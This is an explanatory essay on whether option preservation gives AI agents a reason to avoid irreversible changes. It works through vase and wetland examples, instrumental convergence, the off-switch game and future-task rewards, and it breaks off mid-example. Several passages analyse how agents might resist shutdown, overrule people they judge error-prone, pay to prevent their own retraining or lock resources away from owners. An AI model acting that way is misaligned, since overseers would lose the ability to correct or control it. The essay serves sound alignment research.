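# Option preservation as a reason for AI agents to avoid irreversible changes

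## The argument and the terms it uses

Option preservation means choosing actions that leave many later courses of action open. An AI agent, meaning a system that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal, often cannot know what it will need later or what people will ask of it, so it has a reason to avoid changes it cannot undo. The hope in discussions of artificial intelligence is that this reason holds for nearly every goal an agent might have. If it does, even an AI that cared nothing for people would leave much of the world as it found it, without anyone having to explain to it what people value.

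A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its direct path. The robot can take a few extra steps to go around the vase or go straight through it, and its task doesn't mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use this case to show why it is hard to instruct an agent: the designer has to specify both what the agent should do and everything it should leave alone. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, observe that an objective that covers only moving the box may implicitly express indifference to the vase. An indifferent robot takes the shorter path, through the vase.

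Perhaps, though, the robot has a reason of its own to go round. The argument for thinking so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent will go on acting for a long time.
2. It cannot foresee what it will need in that time.
3. Irreversible changes remove options, an option being a future state or course of action that the agent can still reach from where it is.
4. So the agent has a reason to avoid irreversible changes, whatever its goal.

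Somebody might ask the robot next week to put flowers in the vase, and if the vase is broken, the robot will fail at that task. People reason about their own affairs in the same way. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) advises the effective altruism movement to avoid or delay steps such as making its brand explicitly political, because they are difficult to take back and the future is very uncertain. The option value of waiting is the extra expected value of being able to decide later, after learning more, compared with committing now.

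The conclusion gives the agent *a* reason, which other reasons can outweigh. The detour costs something too.

### Side effects and irreversible changes

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. A change is irreversible if a stated agent with stated means can no longer reach some earlier state afterward. Many changes are both, as with the vase, but a change can be one without being the other. A robot that nudges a chair out of place has caused a side effect, but it can push the chair back. A cook who breaks eggs for an omelette has made an irreversible change that the task required. The option-preservation argument concerns irreversibility, so it gives the robot no reason to leave the chair alone. It gives the cook some reason to keep the eggs whole, but the need to make the omelette outweighs that reason.

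The words "by a stated agent with stated means" matter because a change can be irreversible for one agent and easy for another to undo. Leike and colleagues built a small grid environment in which an agent moves from cell to cell towards a goal, with a box in its way. The agent can push the box but cannot pull it. On the shorter path, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays for good. On the longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can still push it back afterwards. The researchers scored the agent with a measure hidden from it, which deducted 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall. A person could get the box out of the corner by picking it up.

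The argument may give the most capable agents the least reason to be careful, because the more an agent can repair, rebuild or replace, the fewer changes are irreversible for it. Whether a change is irreversible also depends on what counts as restoring the earlier state. For a robot that needs something to hold flowers, replacing a broken vase with an identical one from a shop restores the situation completely, but it does not for an owner who inherited the original.

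### The vase as a decision problem

Most of the formal work on this subject uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which models choice using states, actions, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In the vase example, a state records where the robot is, whether it has delivered the box, and whether the vase is whole. Some actions lead from states where the vase is whole to states where it is broken, and irreversibility in the model means only that no actions lead back.

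A reward function and a discount factor turn this map into a decision problem. The reward function gives each state a number, which the agent tries to accumulate. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. At γ = 0.5 a reward loses half its weight with every step of delay, while at γ = 0.99 it loses one percent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most expected discounted reward possible under a given reward function. Within the model, "the agent has a reason to avoid a change" means that avoiding the change would raise the agent's expected discounted reward, other things equal.

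An example with invented numbers illustrates the premises. The robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the box and nothing otherwise. The direct route, which breaks the vase, takes four steps, and the detour takes six. With a discount factor of γ, the direct route is worth γ⁴ and the detour is worth γ⁶. Since γ⁴ is larger than γ⁶ whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy breaks the vase at every such discount factor. The states include the vase's condition, but the reward does not depend on it.

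Now let the robot's working life continue. With probability *p*, somebody will ask it at step 30 to put flowers in the vase, a task also worth 1, and the robot can neither mend the vase nor get another. Going round is now worth γ⁶ + *p*γ³⁰, while going through is still worth γ⁴. The detour is the better choice when

*p* > (γ⁴ − γ⁶) / γ³⁰.

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is about 0.026. A 2.6 percent chance that the flowers will be needed later is therefore enough to make the robot go around the vase, even though its present task has not changed. The argument is most persuasive in cases like this, where a small chance of later need leads the robot to protect something the designer forgot to mention.

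At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 2.9, which is higher than any probability can be, so the robot breaks the vase even if the flower task is certain to come. Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the probability that the process continues for another step. On that reading, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step and only about a 4 percent chance of still running at step 30, so preserving the vase for use then is worth little. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise, that the agent will act for a long time.

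The argument also depends on a link between the vase and some later task. If *p* is zero, the detour is not worthwhile, however patient the agent is, because the vase has no value of its own in the calculation.

### From one goal to almost any goal

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The robot's final goals are the tasks that earn it reward, and keeping the vase whole is instrumental to one of them. Proponents of option preservation hope that agents will have instrumental goals of this kind even when their final goals have nothing to do with humans.

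The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, so we cannot assume that a clever enough machine will be kind. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, implies that such machines would still be somewhat predictable. It states that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that these values are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." A convergent instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps with most final goals.

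Bostrom's examples of instrumentally convergent goals include self-preservation and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Later writers have added to the list, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names keeping one's options open as a candidate. The option-preservation argument is therefore a special case of instrumental convergence and shares the weaknesses of the general thesis.

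The phrase "whatever its goal" is too strong if taken literally. An agent whose final goal is to smash this particular vase has no reason to spare it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a less contrived case, in which a superintelligent agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk. So would pausing to keep options open that it will never use. Bostrom's wording, "a wide range of final goals", is defensible, but it doesn't specify how wide the range is or whether the agents people actually build fall within it.

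The other weak point is the word "therefore". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's sentence joins. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal, and the second is that the agent is likely to pursue them. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow adds that being a billionaire might well be useful to him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. In the same way, an intact vase would be useful at step 30 to the robot with γ = 0.9, but not useful enough to justify two steps of delay.

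In an essay on the web forum LessWrong, the author argues for a much bolder version of the thesis: keeping future possibilities open is a convergent instrumental goal for *any* sufficiently advanced intelligence that faces deep uncertainty. Such an intelligence does not know what abilities it will gain, what its environment will contain, or, if it can modify itself, whether its present goals are the right ones. Closing off possibilities early would then almost always be a strategic mistake, and restraint would be the sensible default. The author concludes that safety might not depend on specifying human values at all, and that such an agent would have reason to keep humans around. According to a note on the essay, it was drafted with AI assistance, and the core thesis is the author's own.

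The essay is useful as a statement of what people hope to get from the argument, but weaker as a defence of it. Its "any" is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's "wide range", and the essay moves quickly from what would be useful to an agent to how the agent would behave. The author concedes that nobody has a workable measure of how many possibilities an action keeps open, and that the essay does not prove that advanced minds would converge on restraint.

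### One result, two readings

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a proof. Its theorems imply that in many MDPs, the optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open. Turner and colleagues present this as grounds for worry, because an agent that is switched off loses nearly all its options, so an agent that keeps its options open has a reason to resist being switched off.

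In a comment on Turner's explanatory post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Matt MacDermott pointed out that the same theorem can be framed as bad news or good news. It is bad news if power-seeking is undesirable and keeping options open is a form of power-seeking, because optimal agents tend to keep their options open. It is good news if irreversible change is undesirable, because agents that keep their options open tend to avoid it. MacDermott did not claim that the second framing was better, but he suspected that if Turner had chosen it, many readers would have been reassured about corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. He concluded that formal results this open to interpretation should not change anyone's views very much.

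A commenter in the thread challenged the claim that preserving options leads agents to avoid irreversible changes. The commenter described the agent's choices as a branching tree with rewards only at the tips. Most goals favour the branch with the most tips, so the agent keeps its options open for a while in order to use them later, but every policy ends at a tip with no options left. MacDermott answered that irreversible choices are unavoidable in such a tree, and proposed one in which a single branch runs in both directions and rewards can lie anywhere. He expected the two-way branch to be the most popular choice across goals, though not necessarily the choice of most goals. For example, if the two-way branch attracted 40 percent of goals and three one-way branches attracted 20 percent each, the reversible choice would be the most popular, but most agents would still make an irreversible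 one.

The two framings are compatible. A robot that steers around a vase because it may need the vase later may also, for the same reason, prevent its owner from turning it off. Whether the argument is reassuring depends on three questions that people often conflate.

An agent may not value options if it expects to stop soon or already knows exactly what it will have to do. The robot with the low discount factor gave up the vase to save two steps.

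An agent can be patient, uncertain and careful in general and still have no use for the particular thing that people want kept. If none of the tasks it might face involves a vase, for example, it will protect other things instead, such as its battery or its access to the room.

An agent that preserves its own options does not necessarily protect people's. If the robot expects to need the vase, it can go around it to avoid breaking it. But it can also lock the vase in a cupboard and keep the key, which preserves the vase and all the robot's options but prevents the owner from using it.

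## When uncertainty makes it worth waiting, and which AI agents are uncertain in that way

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions about land. A government can drain a marsh or flood a valley in any year, but it cannot easily restore either. It also tends to know more about what the farmland or the dam will yield than about what the wild land is good for. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed this problem, as did Claude Henry the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarize the common result: a decision-maker has reason to delay an all-or-nothing investment, even at some cost, if the future benefits are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more about the benefits.

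This reason to wait applies to AI agents as well as to governments and people, but an agent has it only if it meets the conditions.

### The wetland

Suppose an agent controls a wetland. Clearing it is worth 10, whether the agent does it now or later. Keeping it has a 0.3 probability of turning out to be worth 24, and is otherwise worth nothing. (The numbers are invented.) If the agent must commit today, it compares 10 with 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 and clears the land.

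Now let the agent wait until it finds out what the wetland is worth. Three times in ten it will find that the wetland is valuable and keep it. The other seven times it will clear the land after all and collect its 10. Waiting is therefore worth

0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 10 = 14.2.

The better of the two commitments was worth 10, so the option value is 4.2. More generally, if two courses of action have uncertain values A and B, committing now yields max(E[A], E[B]), where E is the expected value, while deciding after learning yields E[max(A, B)]. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the difference between them is the option value. Environmental economists call it "quasi-option value" because they already used "option value" for a quantity that depends on people's aversion to risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that the gain from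 waiting also exists for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. The agent in the example is indifferent to risk, since it only adds up expected values.

The 4.2 is also the chance that clearing at once would be a mistake, 0.3, multiplied by the size of the mistake, 14. Outcomes in which clearing was right add nothing to it, so only the outcomes that would make the agent regret having committed give it a reason to wait. If the wetland might turn out to breed mosquitoes and be worth −50, waiting would still be better than clearing by 4.2, because in that case the agent clears the land anyway. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) discusses a version of this under the name "good news principle", adapting an idea of the economist Ben Bernanke's.

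Waiting is different from deciding to preserve, because the agent that waits still clears the wetland in seven cases out of ten. The OECD chapter, which works through a forest example of the same form, shows that waiting also beats a permanent commitment to preservation whenever there is some outcome in which clearing would be better. Here waiting is worth 14.2 and permanent preservation 7.2. Option value therefore counts against making the wetland a permanent reserve as well as against clearing it now.

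The wetland can also be lost after a delay if the decision keeps coming up again. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* points out that a social movement that keeps getting the chance to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually if the probability of doing so never falls below some floor. With a floor of 1 percent a year, the wetland has at most a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 5 percent chance of lasting three centuries.

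### What makes the option value vanish

If the agent will learn nothing by waiting, it will face the same choice later, 10 against 7.2, so it may as well clear the land now. Learning a little may not help either. Suppose the agent can commission a survey that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the wetland is valuable. A favourable result raises the probability that the wetland is valuable from 0.3 to about 0.63. Keeping it is then worth about 15, so the agent keeps it, and the option value is about 2.0. If the survey is right only 60 percent of the time, a favourable result raises the probability to 0.39, and keeping the wetland is worth 9.4. The agent then clears it whatever the result, so the option value is zero. The survey must be right more than 62.5 percent of the time to change the agent's decision.

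Waiting has no option value if the agent will never learn more, or if it already knows whether the wetland is worth nothing or 24. The option value is highest when the agent is nearly indifferent between its two commitments. In the example, it peaks at 5.8, when the probability is about 0.42.

A sufficiently impatient agent also has no reason to wait. If it multiplies whatever it receives after waiting by less than about 0.70, then 14.2 falls below 10 and the agent clears the land today. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step will wait up to 34 steps for the information, while one with γ = 0.9 will wait only three. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that investors should go ahead only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of waiting for more information.

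Arrow and Fisher also assume that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. But sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. If it doesn't know how well crops would grow on the drained soil, it may never find out by leaving the whole wetland alone, and the value of information becomes a reason to drain a small part of it.

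Finally, the value of 24 has to be value to the agent. If none of the agent's possible goals uses the wetland, just as no later task needs the vase, waiting is worth 10 at best, and the agent clears the land.

Economists have measured few option values in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but much less than ordinary questions of valuation did, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In contrast, a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, found a large option value. The implied cost of giving up a year's learning was more than 75 percent of what respondents would pay for the improvement, though the sample was small and the survey measured only stated willingness to pay. The Costa Rican result seems the more useful warning, since it suggests that an agent's treatment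 of a forest may depend mostly on how much the agent values the forest, with option value as a correction.

### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

The agent in the wetland example is unsure about a fact, but it could instead be unsure about what it will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. Ahn and Sarver, who extend this work, give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak, so she prefers a restaurant that serves both.

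Suppose a diner is equally likely to crave either of two dishes, and the dish she craves is worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her on average, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew her order, the larger menu would be no better than a menu with just that dish. Kreps asked which preferences over menus follow this pattern, and economists have since read such preferences as a sign that a person is uncertain about her future tastes.

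That reading infers uncertainty from behaviour. Anyone who hopes an AI agent will keep its options open has to start from uncertainty instead, first showing that the agent is uncertain about what it will want and that it cares about satisfying those future wants. If both are true, the effect can be strong. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives option values for assets such as biodiversity from uncertainty about future preferences, and finds that under certain conditions they amount to a lower discount rate on future benefits.

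The second requirement can fail even when the first holds. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer a commitment. Suppose the diner is on a diet and wants to eat salad tonight, but thinks there is a one-half chance that she will crave steak. She currently values salad at 10 and steak at nothing. A restaurant that serves only salad is then worth 10 to her, and one that serves both is worth 5, because she would order steak if she craved it. She is as unsure of her future tastes as before, but she now prefers to have fewer options.

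Dekel and colleagues also build on Kreps's later reinterpretation of his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, circumstances that a person cannot list in advance but knows may arise. This helps the option-preservation argument because an agent could in principle keep things for uses it cannot yet name, though it may not. Ahn and Sarver characterise the case in which a person completely overlooks a taste that later turns up, and so gives no weight to the options that taste would need.

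### When the agent chooses how much to clear

Arrow and Fisher's result covers a choice between clearing land and keeping it. An agent can often clear only part of the land, such as 10 or 60 percent, and the benefits may not rise in proportion to the area cleared. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning more later can then be a reason to clear either more or less land at first.

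In his condition, *x* is the amount the agent clears at first, and J is the best value it can expect afterwards, given *x* and its beliefs by then. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, towards certainty one way or the other, while their average remains the present belief. The first decision depends on the slope of J, which is how much an extra unit of *x* changes J. If that slope is a concave function of the agent's beliefs, one that bends downwards, spreading the beliefs lowers the slope's average, so an extra unit of clearing is worth less and the agent clears less. If the slope is convex, the agent clears more. Irreversibility is not part of the condition.

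In one of Epstein's examples, the prospect of information can lead a person to keep fewer options open. She divides her wealth over three periods. What she saves in the second period will earn an unknown return, and she will learn something about that return at the start of the period. Saving more in the first period leaves her with more options. The prospect of information makes her save more if she is happy to shift consumption from one period to another, but less if she mostly wants every period to be about equally good. In the second case, the information will improve the last two periods by helping her divide what remains between them, so she consumes more now to even things up.

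Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find a similarly delicate result for a substance that may prove toxic, where the damage depends on accumulated use. The prospect of better science gives society a reason to keep using the substance, since it can cut back once it knows the danger, but also a reason to cut back now, since adapting later will leave it more exposed in the meantime. They show that expected scientific progress favours the early cut only if prudence, a measure of how strongly a person saves against future risk, is more than twice that person's risk aversion. For the most common family of utility functions, with constant relative risk aversion *r*, prudence is (*r* + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is *r*/*c* at consumption *c*, so the condition reduces to *r* < 1.

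Narain and colleagues think economists drew too gloomy a lesson from all this. They argue that several published conditions, including Gollier and colleagues', are sufficient but not necessary for learning to favour flexibility. They also argue that in some apparent counterexamples, other economists misidentified the flexible choice. For example, a firm that must fix its capital now but can hire labour later may be more flexible with little capital if labour is a good substitute for capital, and with a lot of capital if it is not. They accept that the saver is a real exception but regard her as a special case, because the benefits of an investment normally just add up over time.

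Many AI agents in the formal literature add up rewards over time, but this does not guarantee that more uncertainty will make them more careful. Epstein's saver also adds up her benefits across periods, and the rule fails for her because those benefits level off steeply within each period. A designer can write a reward function with that shape. More uncertainty is a good reason for more care in simple choices like the wetland, but not for every rational agent.

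### When waiting closes options too

The example so far assumes that both the wetland and the opportunity to clear it remain while the agent waits. Suppose instead that the opportunity lapses with probability *q*, perhaps because a permit expires. Waiting is then worth 7.2 + 7(1 − *q*), which beats clearing at once only if *q* is below 0.6. Above that, an agent that wants to keep its options should clear the land today, because if it waits, it will more likely than not lose the option to clear.

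Pindyck describes two irreversibilities in climate policy that work in opposite directions. Society cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, which favors waiting, and it cannot quickly remove the pollution that accumulates if it spends nothing, which favors acting now. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year for the first ten years, after which the yearly damage will turn out to be either $10 or $30. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, adopting the policy now gains $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage proves high gains $0.087 billion more. This result assumes that 2 percent of the pollution dissipates each year. If only 1 percent does, adopting the policy now is better than waiting by $0.162 billion.

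So changing one physical constant, with the same uncertainty and the same agent, is enough to switch the decision from waiting to acting now. Discounting can also favour either choice. It led the impatient agent to clear the wetland at once because the reward for clearing came first. In Pindyck's model, a higher discount rate favours delay because the cost comes first and the benefits arrive over decades.

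An AI agent that tries to preserve its options will therefore not always wait. If a pipe is leaking in the room with the vase, waiting for instructions also has irreversible effects, and the robot may keep more options open by breaking down a door to reach the valve. Whether its owner would want that depends on how much they value the door.

### A fixed goal in an uncertain world

An agent whose only goal, now and forever, is to grow as much wheat as possible is uncertain only about the world, not about what it wants. The wetland might hold back floods or shelter insects that pollinate other crops in the rotation. If there is a 0.3 chance that the wetland is worth 24 in wheat, the whole calculation applies and the agent waits. To that extent, it is right to hope that even an indifferent machine would be careful.

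This reason to wait is temporary, however, because the agent will act once it has learned what it needs to know. In seven cases out of ten, it will clear the wetland a few seasons later than it would have without waiting. A more capable agent would presumably finish its survey sooner, which would shorten the delay. The agent also values the wetland only for its function, so if a reservoir would hold back the floods more cheaply, the wetland's option value falls to whatever the reservoir cannot replace.

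### An assistant waiting for its next task

An assistant that does whatever people ask is closer to the diner. In one sense its goal is fixed, because it always aims to carry out its tasks, but it doesn't know what those tasks will be. If there is a 0.3 chance that its owner will later ask for something that needs the wetland, and doing it would be worth 24, the assistant should keep the wetland for now.

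Option preservation is most promising for an assistant that does not know what people will ask it to do next. It remains uncertain because new requests keep coming and nobody can list them in advance. Because its possible tasks come from people, it also has reason to preserve the kinds of things people ask about.

The condition an AI agent may not meet is giving weight to the future. An agent rewarded only for its present task behaves as though later value were discounted to zero, even if it can predict that other tasks will follow. Similarly, a contractor paid by the job has no financial reason to leave the site tidy for the next firm. A designer can supply this weight by rewarding the agent for staying able to do later tasks, as Krakovna and colleagues do with their future-task reward.

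The agent's estimate of what people will ask for also has to be roughly right. If it gives the wetland task a probability of 0.01, waiting has a value of 10.14, and the agent will clear the land if delay reduces that value by even 2 percent.

### An agent unsure of its objective

A third kind of agent has a fixed objective that it does not fully know. For example, it may be supposed to do what is good for a certain person but have only partial evidence about what that is. The person can tell it more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) is a small model of this situation. A robot is considering an action and can take it, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person either allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Being off is worth 0.

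The wetland example is an instance of this game. Relative to leaving the wetland alone, clearing it is worth 10 if the wetland is worthless and 10 − 24 = −14 if it is valuable. A robot that clears without asking expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 14 = 2.8. If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, she allows the clearing when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. Deferring gains 4.2, the same option value as before. In general, deferring to such a person is worth E[max(U, 0)], while the robot's best choice without her is worth max(E[U], 0). The first is larger as long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good. The robot leaves the off-switch alone because the person's choice to use it or not tells the robot whether the action is good.

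This result is more encouraging than the wheat grower's because the agent keeps an option open for a person. Its two weaknesses both follow from the conditions for option value.

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 11.2*e*, and the robot does better to ignore her once *e* exceeds 0.375. This matches the survey's break-even accuracy of 62.5 percent, because the person's answer plays the same role for the robot as the survey did. The robot should tolerate less error as it becomes more confident. If it comes to believe with probability 0.95 that clearing is good, it should overrule anyone who errs more than about 7 percent of the time. An agent that learns about people's wishes by watching them will grow more confident, and its reason to defer will fade for the same reason that the wheat grower stopped waiting.

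The other weakness is that the robot may be confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a setting in which a robot serves a reward function that only the person knows. The robot has an incentive to obey a shutdown command because it treats the command as evidence about what is valuable. Carey constructed cases in which an error in the robot's model of the possible reward functions removes that incentive. If the programmers left out every hypothesis on which wetlands matter, then when the person reaches for the switch to save the wetland, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake. Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people can verify, rather than relying on an entire prior being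 right.

His objection applies to more than off-switches. The designer of the robot with the vase hoped that option value would protect what he had forgotten to mention. But an agent that is uncertain only among the objectives its designer thought of will protect only what those objectives use, so it still has no reason to protect the vase. A broad prior over objectives would help, but someone has to write it or train it in, and it has to stay broad while the agent learns.

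### An agent that expects its goals to change

People retrain AI systems, so an agent may foresee that its goals will differ next year. Even if it cannot know what it will want, it may remove options now to stop its future self from using them for different goals, much as a dieter throws out sweets to avoid eating them later.

Suppose that our agent wants cleared land and now sees no value in wetlands. Clearing this wetland at once is worth 10 to it. It expects a 0.3 chance that retraining will make it value the wetland at 24, and a 0.7 chance that its goal will stay the same. If it judges each outcome by the goal it will have at the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 24 = 14.2, so it waits. If it judges every outcome by its present goal, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, because there is a 0.3 chance that its future self will keep the wetland, which now seems a waste. The agent then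 clears the wetland at once *because* it may later want to keep it. If the diggers could not come until after the retraining, it would be willing to give up as much as 3 to prevent the retraining.

The two responses cannot both be the default. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental values includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, and an agent that does so has no use for options that only a different goal would want. (Gallow puts this claim about desire preservation to a decision-theoretic test with randomly chosen desires.)

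Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument concerns means-rationality, which means taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. According to their abstract, an agent that gives up its goal does not neglect the means to any goal it still has. It pursues the goal until the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal to pursue.

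A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper answers this with one of the paper's own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. On the paper's account, she is never irrational if she doesn't press it, because she paints on the first day and no longer cares about the goal on the second. The critic replies that she goes wrong when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that means-rationality does not forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will have dropped by the time one fails.

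Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify how the agent scores the future. Another commenter notes that an agent can maximise the expected sum of future outcomes as valued by its current goal, or as valued by whatever goal it has at each later time. The first kind of agent presses the button. A further commenter reports that Everitt and colleagues had reached the same conclusion earlier, that an agent that evaluates the future with its current goal will resist changes to that goal. The critic seems to be right about such agents. Southan replies that Marian could foresee the failure and regard it as irrelevant, but this describes an agent that scores the future in some other way. Southan adds that the paper does not claim that AIs will change their goals, only that they would not be instrumentally irrational if they did.

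The commenter points out that the second kind of agent, if it can modify itself, will immediately adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy. An agent that is content with any state of the world has no reason to keep a wetland, or anything else. So although this agent sounds like the flexible one that proponents of option preservation want, it stays flexible only while someone else controls what its goals become.

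The option-preservation argument also wouldn't gain much if Southan and colleagues were right. If means-rationality doesn't require Marian to protect the goal she has today, it can hardly require her to save paint for a goal she may have tomorrow, since she doesn't have that goal now. The timing problem would remove one reason to expect agents to defend their goals, but it wouldn't give any reason to expect them to stay flexible.

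An agent can doubt its goals only by some standard that they might fail to meet, such as what a person wants or what the agent would endorse on reflection. This limits the bolder thesis that any advanced intelligence would preserve possibilities because it cannot be sure its present goals are the right ones. An agent that has such a standard and can learn more about it has the same reason to wait as the robot in the off-switch game, and can lose that reason in the same ways. An agent with no such standard can still predict that its goals will change, but that prediction alone may lead it to clear the wetland before they change.

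## Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible

An agent receives the future-task reward at every step for still being able to do other tasks. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared agents that had this reward with agents that had only their ordinary reward. The latter broke the vase in every episode.

### A second task that nobody has set yet

The setup has two tasks in sequence. The agent knows the first, such as carrying the box across the room, but not the second. Nobody tidies the room in between, so the second task starts from whatever state the agent left behind. If the vase broke during the first task, it is still broken when the second begins.

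The second task is imaginary. The agent never carries it out, but estimates at each step how well it could do on the tasks that might come next. In state *s* it then receives an added reward of

β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · V∗ᵢ(s).

- V∗ᵢ(s) is the most the agent could earn on future task *i* if it started from *s*. Each future task consists of reaching one particular goal state, which pays 1. If the quickest route takes N steps, V∗ᵢ(s) is γᴺ, and if no route exists, it is 0. (When N depends on chance, V∗ᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ.)
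- F(i) is the probability that task *i* comes next, so the sum over all tasks, Σᵢ, is the expected value of the next task. Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely to be the goal.
- D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in *s*. Otherwise it is 1 − γ, which on their reading of γ is the probability that the current task stops at that step and the next one begins.
- β is a number the designer chooses, which sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

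In the vase example, as before, the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box, and the direct route takes four steps while the detour takes six. Suppose the direct route breaks the vase at step 2, and every task that remains possible is always ten steps away, which makes it worth about 0.9 at γ = 0.99. D(s) spreads the added rewards so that their total doesn't depend on the length of the route. If the robot keeps every task possible, that total is 0.9β. If a fraction *f* of the possible tasks need the vase whole, breaking it reduces the total by 0.9β × *f* × γ². The detour reduces the discounted delivery reward by γ⁴ − γ⁶, or about 0.019. The robot therefore goes around the vase if β*f* is more than about 0.022. At β = 1, this means that more than about 2.2 percent of the possible tasks must need the vase whole.

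At γ = 0.9, the robot in the original example broke the vase even when the flower task was certain to come. Here the threshold for β*f* rises to about 0.44 at that discount, but the designer can compensate by raising β. With β = 10, the robot goes around the vase if at least about 4.4 percent of the tasks need the vase intact. Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its current task.

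Krakovna and colleagues also didn't have to tell the agent that vases matter. If each state records whether the vase is whole, and every state is equally likely to be the next goal, then half of the possible tasks need a whole vase. The method's main attraction is that it protects things the designer never thought to mention. But if the states also record whether the floor has a scratch, half of the possible tasks need an unscratched floor, so the agent will protect the floor's finish as carefully as the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that later work could learn F from human feedback. That would help with the scratch, but people would again have to do some of the work of telling the agent what they value.

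### Why it is not enough to be able to go back

Earlier researchers rewarded agents for being able to return to their starting state. This reversibility reward is a special case of the future-task reward in which the only future task is to reach the starting state.

The special case fails when the current task needs an irreversible step. A cook who breaks an egg for an omelette can no longer return to the starting state, so the reversibility reward falls to zero and can't fall further if the cook then sets the kitchen on fire. If the reward instead covers many possible future tasks, breaking the egg rules out only the tasks that need that egg whole, while the fire rules out nearly all the others.

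The same thing happens in Leike and colleagues' box grid. Even if the agent takes the longer path and then pushes the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't return to the exact starting state whichever way it pushes. An agent rewarded only for reversibility therefore has no reason to take the longer path, so it takes the shortest one and pushes the box into the corner.

### Stopping other people from using things up

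An agent rewarded for keeping tasks possible also has a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. For example, it could take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because eating it would make every future task involving the food impossible.

Krakovna and colleagues define this problem using a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent should depart from the baseline only to complete its current task. An added reward creates an interference incentive if, without the task reward, some other policy would receive more of the added reward than the baseline policy.

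Their smallest example has two states. The world starts in x₀, where, say, the food is still on the plate. If the agent does nothing, the world moves to x₁, where the food is gone, and stays there. The agent can instead keep the world in x₀. The next task's goal is x₀ with probability F(0) and x₁ with probability F(1).

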